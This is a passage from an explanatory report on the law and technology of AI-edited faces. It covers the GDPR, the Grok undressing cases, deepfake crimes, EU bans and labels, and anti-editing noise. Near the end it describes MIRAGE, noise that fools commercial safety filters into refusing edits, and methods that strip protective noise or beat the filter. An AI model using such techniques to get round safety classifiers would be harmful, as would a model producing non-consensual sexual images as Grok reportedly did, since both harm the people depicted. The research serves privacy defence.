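Someone who trains a LoRA on selfies and generates pictures of themselves on their own computer has no duties under the GDPR, because the household exemption applies and the data is their own in any case. If they publish the pictures, they expose only themselves, unless a friend appears in the background.

Suppose Ana's friend uploads the party picture to a cloud service and asks it to generate an image of her laughing. The friend is probably exempt from the GDPR, because Recital 18 says that personal activities can include online activity. The company still needs a legal ground under Article 6 to process Ana's data. It can't rely on its contract, which is with the friend, and nobody has asked for Ana's consent.

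That leaves legitimate interests. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the body of EU privacy regulators, sets out a three-step test for them in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). The company must name a lawful, clear and real interest, show that the processing is necessary for it, and check that the person's own interests don't outweigh it. Drawing the picture a customer ordered is a real interest, and the company needs the photo to do it.

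The third step depends largely on what Ana could reasonably expect. The EDPB would look at whether she has any relationship with the company and at the context the picture came from. If the company makes one edit and promptly deletes the picture, its case looks fairly good. It looks much weaker if the company keeps her face to train its next model, since Ana has never dealt with the company and wouldn't expect that. The AEPD likewise warns that a photo being in a chat group isn't general permission to feed it to AI tools.

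If the friend posts the generated laugh on an open profile, *Lindqvist* applies. The friend becomes a controller, the person who decides why and how to process the data, and needs a legal ground and has to answer Ana's requests. Sending it to the five people who were at the party is probably still a private matter, but it is doubtful that sending it to a club chat with 400 members is. National exceptions for journalism, art and free expression can protect satire, so a labelled parody of a president is easier to defend than a generated picture of Ana.

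Spain has fined someone for making images public in this way, though those images were far worse. After fake nude images of girls circulated in the town of Almendralejo in 2023, the AEPD fined a person €2,000 for breaching data-protection law by using real minors' faces and distributing the images. The fine fell to €1,200 because the person admitted responsibility and paid voluntarily, according to The Star's *Spain issues fine for AI-generated sexual images of minors* (2025). The agency said it was punishing the distribution.

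The GDPR's exemption for personal use still applies when the subject is a child. A parent who edits a family picture to open a toddler's closed eyes is therefore exempt. Posting pictures of children publicly can fall outside the exemption. In 2020 a Dutch court ordered a grandmother to remove pictures of her grandchildren from Facebook and Pinterest after their mother objected, because the court couldn't establish that the posts were purely private.

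Young people who share pictures through messaging apps aren't guaranteed an exemption either. In one Spanish case, a mother told the AEPD that someone had taken her daughter's picture from an Instagram story, altered it so that she looked naked and was spreading it. The AEPD's *Resolución de procedimiento de apercibimiento* (a decision in a warning procedure) concerns a pupil's complaint that two classmates had photographed him in class, made a meme and spread both pictures on WhatsApp. Neither case is about an innocent family edit, but they show that the agency takes up complaints about pictures passed between teenagers by phone.

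### Is a file trained on a face personal data?

Ana's friend may have deleted the photos and kept the LoRA, which contains no picture of her, only adjusted weights. EDPB Opinion 28/2024 says that models built specifically to supply information about the people in their training data can't count as anonymous, and gives the example of a generative model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice. A LoRA that makes a generator draw Ana's face is nearly the same case, so it is very probably personal data too.

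Under the EDPB's test, regulators have to judge separately whether each general model is anonymous. Training may leave personal data "absorbed" in a model's parameters, even though no record of it can be looked up there. A model is anonymous only if, given all the means someone might reasonably use, it is very unlikely that data about people in the training set could be extracted from it or obtained through queries, whether on purpose or by accident.

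For image generators, the answer depends on the person. A model that draws a celebrity when a user types the name clearly reveals information about that celebrity. For someone who appears twice among millions of training photos, the chance of extracting information about them may be negligible. In the Arc2Face test described earlier, the output rarely resembled the nearest training photo, but this doesn't show whether training faces can be recovered, because the input faces weren't in the training data. A proper check would try to recover faces that were.

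Whether the LoRA file is personal data matters most when it leaves the friend's computer. At home, it is personal data, but the friend is exempt. If the friend uploads it to a model-sharing website, it becomes a published tool for generating images of Ana, and both the friend and the website may have duties. The EDPB also expects a company that deploys someone else's model to assess whether its developer trained it lawfully. The EDPB's Opinion 28/2024 doesn't cover the special rules for biometric and other sensitive data, and it guides regulators but doesn't bind courts.

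### Russmedia and the duty to check

Platforms that publish users' pictures have long relied on a rule that a mere host isn't liable for content it doesn't know about. In December 2025 the CJEU limited that defence in *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), which concerned Russmedia, the owner of a Romanian advertising website. In August 2018 an anonymous user placed an advertisement there that falsely said a woman was offering sexual services and included her photos and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other sites had already copied it.

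A Romanian court awarded the woman €7,000, but an appeal court sided with the company, treating it as a mere host. On a further appeal, the case went to the CJEU, which held that Russmedia was itself a controller because the advertisement reached the public only through its website. The operator must identify advertisements with sensitive data before publishing them and check whether the advertiser is the person shown. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse the advertisement unless the person shown has given explicit consent or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take measures against copying, and the hosting rule doesn't excuse it from these duties.

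The Court treated the advertisement as sensitive data about the woman even though it was false, which matters for generated pictures because a fake sexual image is also untrue. The ruling would fit a case like Emily Schuman's fairly well if it happened in Europe, since the fake drug advertisement also used her picture without her consent. A court would have to decide whether showing her holding a weight-loss drug reveals something about her health. If it doesn't, the duty to check beforehand wouldn't apply in the same form.

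Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling extends. Slaughter and May, a London law firm, expects wide consequences for platforms and says they need to prevent unlawful personal data from appearing or find and remove it quickly. EU Law Analysis (2025) reports that some commentators think the decision reshapes the duties of online operators, while others question whether it applies beyond the facts of the case. An advertising site can hold back a listing until someone checks it, but this would be far harder for a social network that publishes posts instantly. The Court's wording also concerns online marketplaces.

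### The authorities' statement and the Grok cases

On 23 February 2026, weeks after X users used Grok to undress people in photos, 61 privacy authorities issued a joint warning, according to the EDPB's *AI-generated imagery and protection of privacy*. The full text, published by Jersey's regulator (JOIC) as *Joint Statement on AI-Generated Imagery and the Protection of Privacy* (2026), covers defamatory pictures as well as sexual ones. The authorities ask organisations to build in strong safeguards, be open about what their systems can do, offer an effective way to request removal, and protect children specifically.

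The signatories include authorities from Britain, France, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea, but none from the United States, where Grok's developer is based. The statement creates no new duties and sets no deadlines. Its main value is in showing that many authorities agree that existing privacy law covers these tools. It is addressed to organisations, not to people who edit pictures at home.

Enforcement has been slower. Ireland's Data Protection Commission leads for the EU because X has its European base there. Its inquiry into the Grok images, announced on 17 February, is examining whether X followed the basic principles of the GDPR, had a legal ground for using the data, built data protection into the design, and assessed the risks beforehand (Data Protection Commission, 2026). It appears not to have reached a decision by early December. The British regulator and several others in the EU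 have also opened investigations. The European Commission has a case against X under a separate platform law, which was still undecided on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026).

Two other Irish actions concern the data used to train Grok, not the pictures it makes. In April 2025 the regulator opened an inquiry into X's use of Europeans' personal data for training, which could lead to fines of up to 4% of global revenue, according to Reuters' *Irish regulator investigates X over use of EU personal data* (2025). EconoTimes' *X Confirms Pause in Grok Bot Data Use After Irish Regulator Request* reports that in November 2026 the regulator asked X to stop training on information about third parties collected by an agent called Grok Bot, and that X confirmed it had suspended the practice.

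Canada has gone further and published findings. X and xAI told the Privacy Commissioner that users were responsible for what they generated, and that the use was "personal" and "artistic". The companies had no process for getting consent from the people shown. The commissioner answered that the companies had built, hosted and profited from the tool and had collected the pictures under their own privacy policies, so the users' private purposes didn't excuse the companies. The same is true under Recital 18 in Europe.

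The commissioner found that sexualised deepfakes require express consent. The commissioner accepted that checking the consent of everyone shown might be impractical, but found that the companies had created that difficulty themselves and should have prevented such pictures by other means. X's privacy assessment didn't cover the newer image model until March 2026, and xAI had rated the occasional generation of sexualised deepfakes as a "low" risk. The investigation didn't examine other deepfakes, so its findings don't establish that a photo app must obtain Engel's consent before editing a picture to open her eyes.

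Canada's privacy commissioner asked the companies to suspend Grok's image tool until they could show that their safeguards worked. The companies refused, but agreed to yearly outside audits and other measures. In June 2026 the commissioner declared the complaint well-founded and still unresolved. The commissioner says the office can't effectively enforce the finding and has asked for stronger powers, according to IAPP's *OPC finds Grok chatbot and deepfakes violated Canada's privacy law*.

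### Access and erasure in practice

If Ana wants to know what has happened to her picture, the GDPR gives her a right to see her data (Article 15). She can also have it erased in many cases (Article 17) and object to processing based on legitimate interests (Article 21). A company normally has a month to respond. She can't use these rights against her friend while the friend is exempt, so she depends on the friend's goodwill to see or erase the pictures on the friend's phone and to learn which service the friend used.

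Her request to the company is hard to fulfil because the upload is probably stored under her friend's account, with nothing to connect it to her name. The company could search its files for her face, but that would mean identifying her biometrically, which Article 9 restricts. Under Article 11, a controller needn't collect extra information just to identify someone for this purpose. The quickest solution is usually for the friend to delete the upload and give the company the date or account details so that it can confirm the deletion.

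Erasing a LoRA made only from her photos is simple if the company can find it. Removing her from a general model is much harder because her photo influenced weights that also encode millions of other people. Public copies are the worst problem. Article 17 requires a controller who published the data to take reasonable steps to tell others using it that she wants it erased, but the Russmedia advertisement had spread before the woman asked for its removal.

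She can also complain to a regulator for free or sue for damages. Regulators can be slow. The Almendralejo investigation began in September 2023, and the fine was reported about two years later. They also have to choose their cases. The AEPD says it pays special attention to loss of control, believable depictions of events that never happened, children and vulnerable people, sexual or humiliating content, and harmful circulation. A regulator is unlikely to pursue a complaint about an unwanted smile in a holiday photo.

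Pressure on companies before anyone complains may help more people. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that ten leading AI firms promised data-protection improvements in October 2026, after the British regulator called for evidence. For Ana, the useful improvement would be a request form that works for people without an account.

### Illinois: a narrower law with stronger remedies

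Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act differs from the GDPR. It protects measurements of the body, including scans of face geometry, but not photographs.

| | GDPR | Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| A photo, real or generated | Personal data | Not covered |
| An identity embedding | Biometric data; strict rule only if the purpose is to identify someone | Probably a scan of face geometry |
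| Someone editing at home | Usually exempt | No general exemption for private use |
| Permission | Consent is one of several legal grounds | Written notice and a written release |
| Remedy | Regulators' fines, or damages for harm | Lawsuits, with $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one |

The Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2019 that a person can sue without showing any harm beyond the violation itself. Facebook paid $650 million to settle a class action over software that suggested whom to tag in photos. In 2024 the state limited damages by counting repeated scans of the same person by the same method as one violation.

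Companies have argued that a measurement taken from a photo should be exempt like the photo itself. A federal judge in Illinois rejected this argument in a 2017 case against Google. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for Facebook's owner, Meta, in a case about people without Facebook accounts, because the numbers its software computed from their faces couldn't identify them. Under that reasoning, the law is more likely to cover an ArcFace embedding, since its purpose is to match faces.

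Whether someone has a claim under the Illinois law therefore depends on how the software works, which can give odd results. Ana may have a claim if a service generates a flattering portrait by computing her embedding without her written release. She may have none if a general editor works directly from the pixels and makes her look drunk, though the GDPR would treat that picture as her personal data.

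## Which other laws protect a person's face?

Data-protection law gives Ana few rights against a friend who generates a picture of her laughing at home. Other laws may help her, depending on what the picture shows and how people use it. The strictest of these laws cover intimate images. The EU also requires labels on some realistic fakes, and laws on publicity and endorsement limit the use of a person's face to sell things. A picture that only gives an ordinary person an ugly expression can fall outside all of these laws.

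### Making, sharing and watching intimate images

*Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, Section 138* (2025) made it a crime in England and Wales to intentionally make an intimate fake, or "purported intimate image", of an adult without that person's consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The offence applies even if nobody else sees the image, and prosecutors don't have to prove a motive. The man in Öhman's example would therefore commit an offence by making his secret deepfake in London, even though it is unclear whether the GDPR applies to him.

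Asking someone else for such an image is also a crime, even if nobody makes the image, and no matter where in the world the person asked is. Both offences are in *Sexual Offences*, part of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. The accused has a defence if they can prove a reasonable excuse. Bailie (2026), in *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*, a briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly, notes that only magistrates' courts can try these offences, so sentences are fairly short.

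Parliament passed the law in the summer of 2025, but the government hadn't yet brought the offence into force when people began using Grok to undress others in images that December. Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) credits the Grok controversy with ending the delay. Ministers signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026) on 15 January, and the offence took effect on 6 February. Someone who made an intimate image of a woman with Grok in the first week of January therefore committed no crime under this section. Sharing such an image had been an offence since 2024, but Grok's own account posted the pictures on X, so it is less clear who shared them.

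The British definition goes beyond nudity and treats a person as exposed when only underwear covers the genitals, buttocks or breasts. It is less certain that a bikini counts.

In Britain, *Purported intimate image generators* also adds an offence of making, adapting or supplying a tool for creating such images. Like the offence of making an image, it may not take effect until ministers bring it into force.

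South Korea has some of the heaviest penalties. According to Bailie, making a sexually explicit deepfake there can bring seven years in prison, and possessing, buying, saving or watching one can bring three. Punishing viewers may reduce demand, but viewers often can't tell whether the person shown consented or whether the image is generated. The Netherlands punishes making or possessing such an image with up to a year in prison. Ireland can impose seven years for sharing one, but only if the person sharing it meant to cause harm or was reckless about causing it.

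In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish a non-consensual intimate image, real or generated. The maximum sentence is two years in prison when the victim is an adult. Generating a picture of an adult and keeping it isn't an offence under this Act, though some states go further. In Florida, for example, generating a sexual picture of an identifiable person without consent can lead to five years in prison.

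The Act also requires platforms that host users' posts to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. Platforms had until 19 May 2026 to set up a process for this. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, enforces the requirement. In the earlier experiment, X removed none of the images reported as non-consensual nudity, so a legal deadline could make a difference. But the victim has to find the picture first, and each altered version may need its own request.

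### The European ban on AI systems

The criminal laws above mostly punish people who make or share pictures, but the EU also bans some of the systems that produce them. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, to prohibit systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. It also prohibits systems that generate child sexual abuse material. According to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026), both bans took effect on 2 December 2026.

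A "provider", meaning a company that puts an AI system on the market, breaks the rule if the system is meant to make such images. It also breaks the rule if a general system foreseeably and repeatedly produces them without significant technical modification and lacks adequate safeguards. The ban can therefore cover an ordinary photo editor or chatbot. The safeguards have to match the state of the art and demonstrably reduce the risk, though the EU doesn't expect them to be perfect. The company also has to respond when people get round them.

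A "deployer", roughly an organisation or professional who uses the system, breaks the rule only by using it to make such images. An advertising agency that uses an image editor with weak safeguards to brighten a portrait does not break the rule.

The ban appears not to cover private users. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people using a system for a personal, non-professional activity, and another article exempts them from deployers' obligations. If so, a man who uses AI at home to undress a colleague in a photo would risk prosecution under criminal law rather than penalties under the AI Act. An EU directive requires member states to criminalise sharing sexually explicit deepfakes by June 2027, according to Bailie, and countries such as the Netherlands already punish making them.

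The "nudifier" ban is also narrower than its nickname suggests. It covers exposed genitals, pubic area, anus, buttocks, female breasts and nipples, and sexually explicit activity. Recital 12 excludes partly nude pictures that show none of these. Many of the January Grok pictures showed women in bikinis or underwear, so a system that made only pictures like those would probably be lawful under this rule, even if the women found them very distressing.

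Under Article 5(1b), changing an existing intimate picture doesn't count unless the change increases the exposure or alters the nature of the sexual activity. Suppose someone edits a real intimate photo of a frightened woman to make her smile. The edit exposes no more of her body, but viewers will now think she was enjoying herself. A court could decide that turning apparent fear into pleasure alters the nature of the activity. Recital 12 doesn't help much here, because its examples of permitted changes are a new background, a text heading and better contrast. Techkoll's article *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, which could settle the point.

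Open models are harder to regulate because anyone can download and change them. In *Addition to the AI Act*, written for AlgorithmWatch, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) support the ban but want it to spare legitimate uses. AlgorithmWatch also warns against holding open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse, according to *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026). Köver reports that someone who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes liable for the new version. It is unclear whether adding a small LoRA file that teaches a model one woman's face and body is a "significant technical modification". If it is, the original developer is less exposed to liability and the person who made the LoRA might be a provider, but many such people are anonymous.

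Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). A small nudifier business with a turnover of €1 million therefore risks at most €70,000. That's a modest deterrent for a firm whose whole business is illegal, so orders to withdraw the product may matter more than the fine.

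National authorities enforce the rule against most companies. The Commission's AI Office handles systems built into very large platforms and systems whose maker also developed the underlying general-purpose model, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The AI Office is therefore responsible for Grok on X.

### Labels for deepfakes

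Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the AI Act has required providers to put a machine-readable mark in the images their systems generate, and deployers to label any deepfakes they publish. Providers of systems on the market before that date had until 2 December to add the marks. A hidden mark doesn't satisfy the deployer's duty, because viewers must be able to see the label without special software.

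Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), a deepfake has to resemble an existing person, object, place, entity or event and falsely appear authentic or truthful. The maker doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the CJEU can settle what the AI Act means.

Minor retouching usually falls outside the definition of a deepfake. The Commission gives colour correction and cosmetic adjustments as examples, but says this depends on how the change affects viewers' perception of the picture. Opening Engel's eyes in a group photo is probably cosmetic. Adding tears to the picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong's arrest probably makes it a deepfake, because the tears change what viewers believe happened.

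The guidelines exempt people who make deepfakes of members of their household, or who make deepfakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media. Ana's friend can therefore post a fake of her crying to a public profile without breaking Article 50, but the GDPR would generally apply to the post. In the Commission's example of a personal Christmas card with deepfakes, the provider of the software still has to mark the pictures, but the person who made the card does not have to label them.

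Someone who regularly earns money from an activity counts as professional, so a paid influencer who posts a deepfake has to label it. A public authority can also be a deployer, and the duty can extend to deployers outside the EU who post on the globally accessible internet. In theory, a White House post like the altered arrest photo would therefore now need a label, though no European regulator seems likely to pursue it.

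The rule is lighter for satire that viewers can easily recognize, since the maker can disclose the fake in a way that doesn't spoil the work. A subtle edit that its publisher later calls a meme wouldn't qualify.

Fines for breaking Article 50 can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026). Fraudsters who run fake advertisements will ignore the rule. A platform that only hosts someone else's deepfake isn't a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to add a label. A label also doesn't make a picture lawful. A company that labelled its fake of Emily Schuman "AI-generated" would still be using her face without permission.

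### Using a face to sell something

The American right of publicity grew out of a case much like Schuman's. In 1902 New York's highest court rejected a claim by Abigail Roberson, whose portrait a flour company had printed on about 25,000 advertisements without asking her. The public disliked the decision, and a year later the state legislature banned the use of a living person's name or picture for advertising or trade without written consent.

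Most US states now recognise a right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their likeness, through statutes or court decisions. States differ on whether it protects people who aren't famous, whether it survives death, and how much a victim can recover. In California, a person whose likeness is knowingly used in advertising without consent can claim $750 or their actual loss, whichever is larger, plus the profits. The $750 minimum helps private people, whose loss may be hard to prove. In 2024, Tennessee extended its law to cover people who distribute software whose main purpose is making unauthorised copies of a person's likeness or voice.

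A victim who can't find the advertiser will want to sue the platform, but US law largely protects platforms from liability for what others post. The law makes an exception for intellectual property claims, and federal courts disagree about whether these include claims under state publicity rights. In 2021, an appeals court let the television presenter Karen Hepp pursue a claim against Facebook over a dating service advertisement that showed her picture. Federal courts in California and other western states follow an older ruling that limits the exception to federal intellectual property rights.

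The NO FAKES Act would give everyone in the country a federal right over realistic digital copies of their face and voice. It would also require platforms to remove copies after a complaint, and exempt news, commentary, satire and parody. Its definition of a digital copy includes real recordings in which someone has materially altered the fundamental character of a person's performance or appearance. Adding tears to a calm face could arguably meet that test, so the bill might cover some expression editing that publicity law doesn't. Its sponsors reintroduced it in April 2025, but Congress doesn't appear to have passed it.

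Denmark has proposed a similar approach through copyright law. It would let people object when someone publicly shares a realistic, digitally generated imitation of them, with exceptions for parody and satire. Some reports treated the change as settled, but Bailie still describes it as a proposal in August 2026, with lawyers debating whether copyright is the right tool and whether anyone needs the new right. Spain also has a bill on the misuse of images and voices, which still had to go through public consultation and parliament when Digital Watch published *New Spanish bill targets AI misuse of images and voices*.

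English law gives people no general right over their own faces. Celebrities rely instead on "passing off", a claim against a business that misleads customers about who endorses it. In a leading 2002 case, the racing driver Eddie Irvine sued a radio station that had taken a photo of him holding a mobile phone and replaced the phone with a radio bearing the station's name. He won because the picture falsely suggested that he endorsed the station. Schuman might win in the same way because her followers trust her recommendations, but Ana probably couldn't because she has no commercial reputation.

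### The cases against X

Regulators can also investigate whether a platform did enough to prevent abuse, without pursuing the users who typed the requests. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January 2026 under the Online Safety Act, which requires platforms to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. Ofcom could fine X up to 10% of the company's worldwide revenue. X restricted Grok within days, but Ofcom continued the investigation because it also covered whether X had broken the law before the changes.

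Ofcom said in February that it couldn't investigate how Grok's separate app and website created illegal images, because of the way the Online Safety Act treats chatbots. The Act mainly covers services on which users encounter each other's content, so a private exchange with a chatbot doesn't fit easily. The law firm Mills & Reeve argued during the controversy that lawmakers had anticipated such images. This argument is fair for images posted on X, but less so for those that stayed inside Grok's own app. Ofcom doesn't appear to have announced a final decision.

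The European Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which obliges very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they create. The Commission is examining whether X did this before it launched Grok's features in the EU. X could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover for a breach. The case was still undecided in early December.

Neither case will compensate the women in the pictures. At best, they will force X to change its systems and discourage other companies from releasing similar tools without testing them. The EU ban now lets the AI Office act more directly, because it can check whether Grok has adequate safeguards without judging X's whole process for managing risk, but it can't apply the ban to what Grok did in January.

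### Three pictures under different laws

Suppose someone uses an ordinary photo of Ana to make three fakes, all posted publicly. In one, she sneers at a colleague who is giving a speech. In another, she smiles beside a weight-loss drug. In the third, she is naked. The table leaves out contract law and assumes that the victim can identify whoever posted the picture.

| Jurisdiction | Mocking expression | Fake endorsement | Intimate image |
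|---|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | Data-protection law; defamation if it seriously harms her reputation | Advertising rules; passing off, mainly for well-known people | A crime to make, request or share |
| EU-wide rules | GDPR; a label only if the maker acts professionally | GDPR; a label; rules against misleading advertising | Ban on AI systems without adequate safeguards; sharing must be a crime by June 2027 |
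| France | A crime to publish if the fake is neither obvious nor disclosed | The same, plus a civil right over one's image | A crime to share, even with a label |
| Denmark, if the proposal passes | A right to object, unless it is parody or satire | The same right | The same right, besides criminal law |
| United States | Defamation or, in some states, "false light" (a misleading portrayal) | State publicity rights | A federal crime to publish; removal within 48 hours |

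Almost everywhere, Ana has the least protection against the mocking expression. It involves no nudity or profit, and a court would find it hard to treat a sneer as a false statement of fact. To win a defamation claim, she would have to show that viewers took it as evidence of how she behaved and that her reputation suffered. In England, the harm must be serious. In the United States, she also has no general data-protection right.

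Some remedies are also faster than others. The victim of an intimate fake can demand that an American platform remove it within two days, while Ana might spend months complaining to a regulator about the sneer, and by then her colleagues will have seen it.

France is the main exception in the table. Article 226-8 of its criminal code punishes anyone who publishes a manipulated image of a person without their consent, unless the manipulation is obvious or expressly disclosed. In 2024 the French parliament extended the article to content that algorithms generate. The offence doesn't depend on nudity, money or the victim's fame, so it can protect a private person from a faked facial expression, but it offers little protection against a humiliating fake that is labelled as one.

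### Free speech and likeness rights

A broader right over one's face would fill the gap, but critics say it would let people suppress speech they dislike. Politicians could use it against satire, companies against critical documentaries, and celebrities' heirs against films about them. American courts strongly protect such speech. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled against the preacher Jerry Falwell, who had sued Hustler magazine over a crude parody advertisement. It held that public figures can't recover damages for the distress a parody causes unless it contains a false statement of fact that the publisher knew was false or published with reckless disregard for whether it was true.

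The same principle has limited laws aimed specifically at deepfakes. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive election deepfakes after the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris challenged it. The state had a real interest in honest elections, but the law restricted too much protected speech.

The NO FAKES Act and the Danish proposal make exceptions for satire and news, but those exceptions help most in court. A platform that faces a fine for keeping an illegal picture but no penalty for deleting a lawful one has good reason to delete whenever someone complains. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital-rights group, opposes the NO FAKES Act partly for this reason. The Take It Down Act's 48-hour deadline raises the same worry, though that law covers a much narrower category of pictures.

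Another reply is that fakes also restrict speech. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann write that sexual deepfakes have a "silencing effect" that limits women's participation in democratic life. Rini and Cohen's point about forced denials also applies here, and it fits Levy Armstrong's case. A rule against faking someone's reaction can protect that person's ability to speak for herself.

This reply justifies some limits, but not a general veto over one's image. The EU defends its own ban as a justified interference with free expression because the ban covers only realistic intimate depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented. That defence wouldn't work for a right covering every realistic picture of a face. The French rule on undisclosed fakes is a better model for facial expressions, since it lets a satirist put tears on a president's face as long as viewers know they are fake.

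## Which safeguards work, and how well?

Most laws on faked faces apply only once someone has made or shared a picture. Technical safeguards can act earlier, some of them before the original photo goes online. Researchers have defeated most kinds of safeguard, but one that fails against an expert can still stop a casual user. The people who asked Grok for bikini pictures in January needed no technical skill, because they only had to type a reply.

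### Noise hidden in a photo

Before posting a photo, people can run it through software that changes the pixels very slightly, so that the photo looks the same to viewers but AI editing tools process it incorrectly. The best-known such tool is PhotoGuard, introduced in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing* (2023). Its developers thought they couldn't prevent all malicious editing, so they tried to make it harder.

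Many editors begin by compressing a photo into a much smaller set of numbers, using a network called an encoder, and then draw the new picture from those numbers. One version of PhotoGuard interferes with this step, as Nasery, Kumar and colleagues explain in *MIRAGE* (2026). It looks for a pattern of noise δ that makes

‖E(x + δ) − E(x)‖

as large as possible, where x is the photo and E is the encoder. The software works out which way to nudge each pixel to increase this distance, nudges them all a little, and repeats the process. Nasery and colleagues ran 200 rounds. A limit on how far any pixel may move keeps the noise hard to see. The editor then starts from the wrong numbers and produces a spoiled picture.

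*Anti-DreamBooth* (2023) uses similar noise against fine-tuning, so that a model trained on someone's photos produces poor images of that person. In tests with four training photos, the protection still worked when two had no added noise, but it weakened when three had none. This is a serious limitation because most people already have unprotected photos online or on friends' phones. The paper suggests that social networks could add the noise to every upload, with support from lawmakers.

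### What compression does to the noise

Photos rarely reach other people unchanged, since platforms compress and resize uploads and people share screenshots. Sun, Lan and colleagues tested eight kinds of protective noise on 100 portraits in *Do Protective Perturbations Really Protect Portrait Privacy under Real-world Image Transformations?* (2026). They compressed each protected portrait to an ordinary JPEG, halved its size, and gave it to a model that edits faces or makes them talk. They compared the output with the same model's output for the unprotected portrait. Their similarity score is 1 when the two are identical, so a lower score means better protection.

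| Noise | Model's task | Score when protected | Score after compression and resizing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-RAP | Editing a face | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| FaceLock | Editing a face | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| PhotoGuard | Making a face talk | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| Mist | Making a face talk | 0.53 | 0.65 |
| Silencer-I | Making a face talk | 0.47 | 0.70 |

All eight scores rose. DF-RAP lost the most, although its developers had designed it to survive the compression that social networks apply. It held up better under compression alone than under compression and resizing together. FaceLock kept more of its effect than the others in the table. The score compares whole pictures and doesn't measure likeness, so even a picture that scores 0.60 could show a recognisable face.

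Noise against fine-tuning has the same weakness. In *Location Matters* (2026), a method from November, software found no face in 89% of the pictures produced by a model trained on protected photos, and the identity match was 0.09. After light JPEG compression of the photos, that share fell to 3% and the identity match rose to 0.66. Heavier compression gave the same identity match, so the lightest setting had already undone most of the protection.

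Some programs remove the protective noise from photos. In *Hierarchical Anti-Aesthetics* (2026), face similarity was 0.498 for a model trained on ordinary photos, 0.220 for one trained on protected photos, and 0.375 for one trained on protected photos that such a program had cleaned, so less than half of the protective effect remained. *Fragile by Design* (2025) found that DreamBooth could again learn the face from protected photos that had been filtered or cleaned.

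Newer methods do better when their developers plan for images being cleaned or compressed. *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization* (2026) trains its noise generator to withstand cleaning. Even a version without this training kept face similarity down to 0.209 after compression, compared with 0.338 for MetaCloak, an earlier method that also allows for such changes. *DUNE* (2026), which protects against face swapping, held up better under cleaning than other noise-based methods at every strength tested. But methods that make more natural-looking changes to the face, such as adding makeup, mostly held up better still.

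A change of model is harder to plan for. *Fast and Strong Image Protection* uses noise designed for one version of the image generator Stable Diffusion. A later version, SDXL, has a different encoder and drawing network, so the noise no longer matches the parts it was designed to disturb. Ana can't know which model someone will use on her photo, which could be one released years from now, and she can't replace the noise in copies that are already public.

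### Making the provider's filter refuse

Nasery and colleagues tested the older kinds of noise on the commercial editors that most people use. They submitted 148 pictures, about a third of which showed people, and counted how often the edit failed.

| Protection | OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 | Google's Nano Banana 2 | xAI's Grok Imagine |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhotoGuard | 7% | 11% | 2% |
| TDAE | 14% | 12% | 7% |
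| MIRAGE | 100% | 89% | 94% |

PhotoGuard hardly worked, and its few successes may overstate its effect, because editing models sometimes fail to follow an instruction for other reasons. TDAE did little better, although its developers designed it to work across models.

MIRAGE, the team's own method, targets the provider's safety filter rather than the image generator. Commercial services check whether an uploaded picture breaks their rules before editing it. MIRAGE adds noise that makes an ordinary photo resemble sexually explicit material to eight publicly available models. The provider's filter tends to make the same mistake, and the service then refuses every request to edit the photo, including harmless ones.

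The noise survived compression, resizing and a simulated screenshot in every case. After the kind of cropping and sharpening that social networks apply to previews, the services still refused 73% to 77% of the time. Nasery and colleagues also tried a stronger attack that needs some technical skill, and the services then refused only 6% to 11% of the time.

At the strength in the table, this protection also sometimes leaves visible marks, because it can change each pixel by up to 16 of 255 brightness levels. At a quarter of that strength, the refusal rate for pictures of people was 50% for OpenAI's model and 17% for Google's. The software needs about 15 minutes per picture on a data-centre graphics processor, so it isn't yet practical for a phone.

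Providers can also change their filters without telling anyone. The success rate against Grok varied considerably between early and mid-June 2026, and OpenAI has released two newer image models since then. Providers regard refusing to edit a party photo as an error, so they have some reason to fix it. Ana might also want it fixed if the noise stopped a friend from editing the picture to open her eyes, or led a social network to treat it as pornography.

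### Refusals and consent checks

Provider filters mostly check what a picture will show, and seldom whether the person in it agreed. This works reasonably well for sexual requests, since a company can refuse all requests to undress someone, but badly for changes of expression. A request such as "make her laugh" is usually harmless, and the filter receives the same photo whether the woman in it, her friend or a stalker uploaded it.

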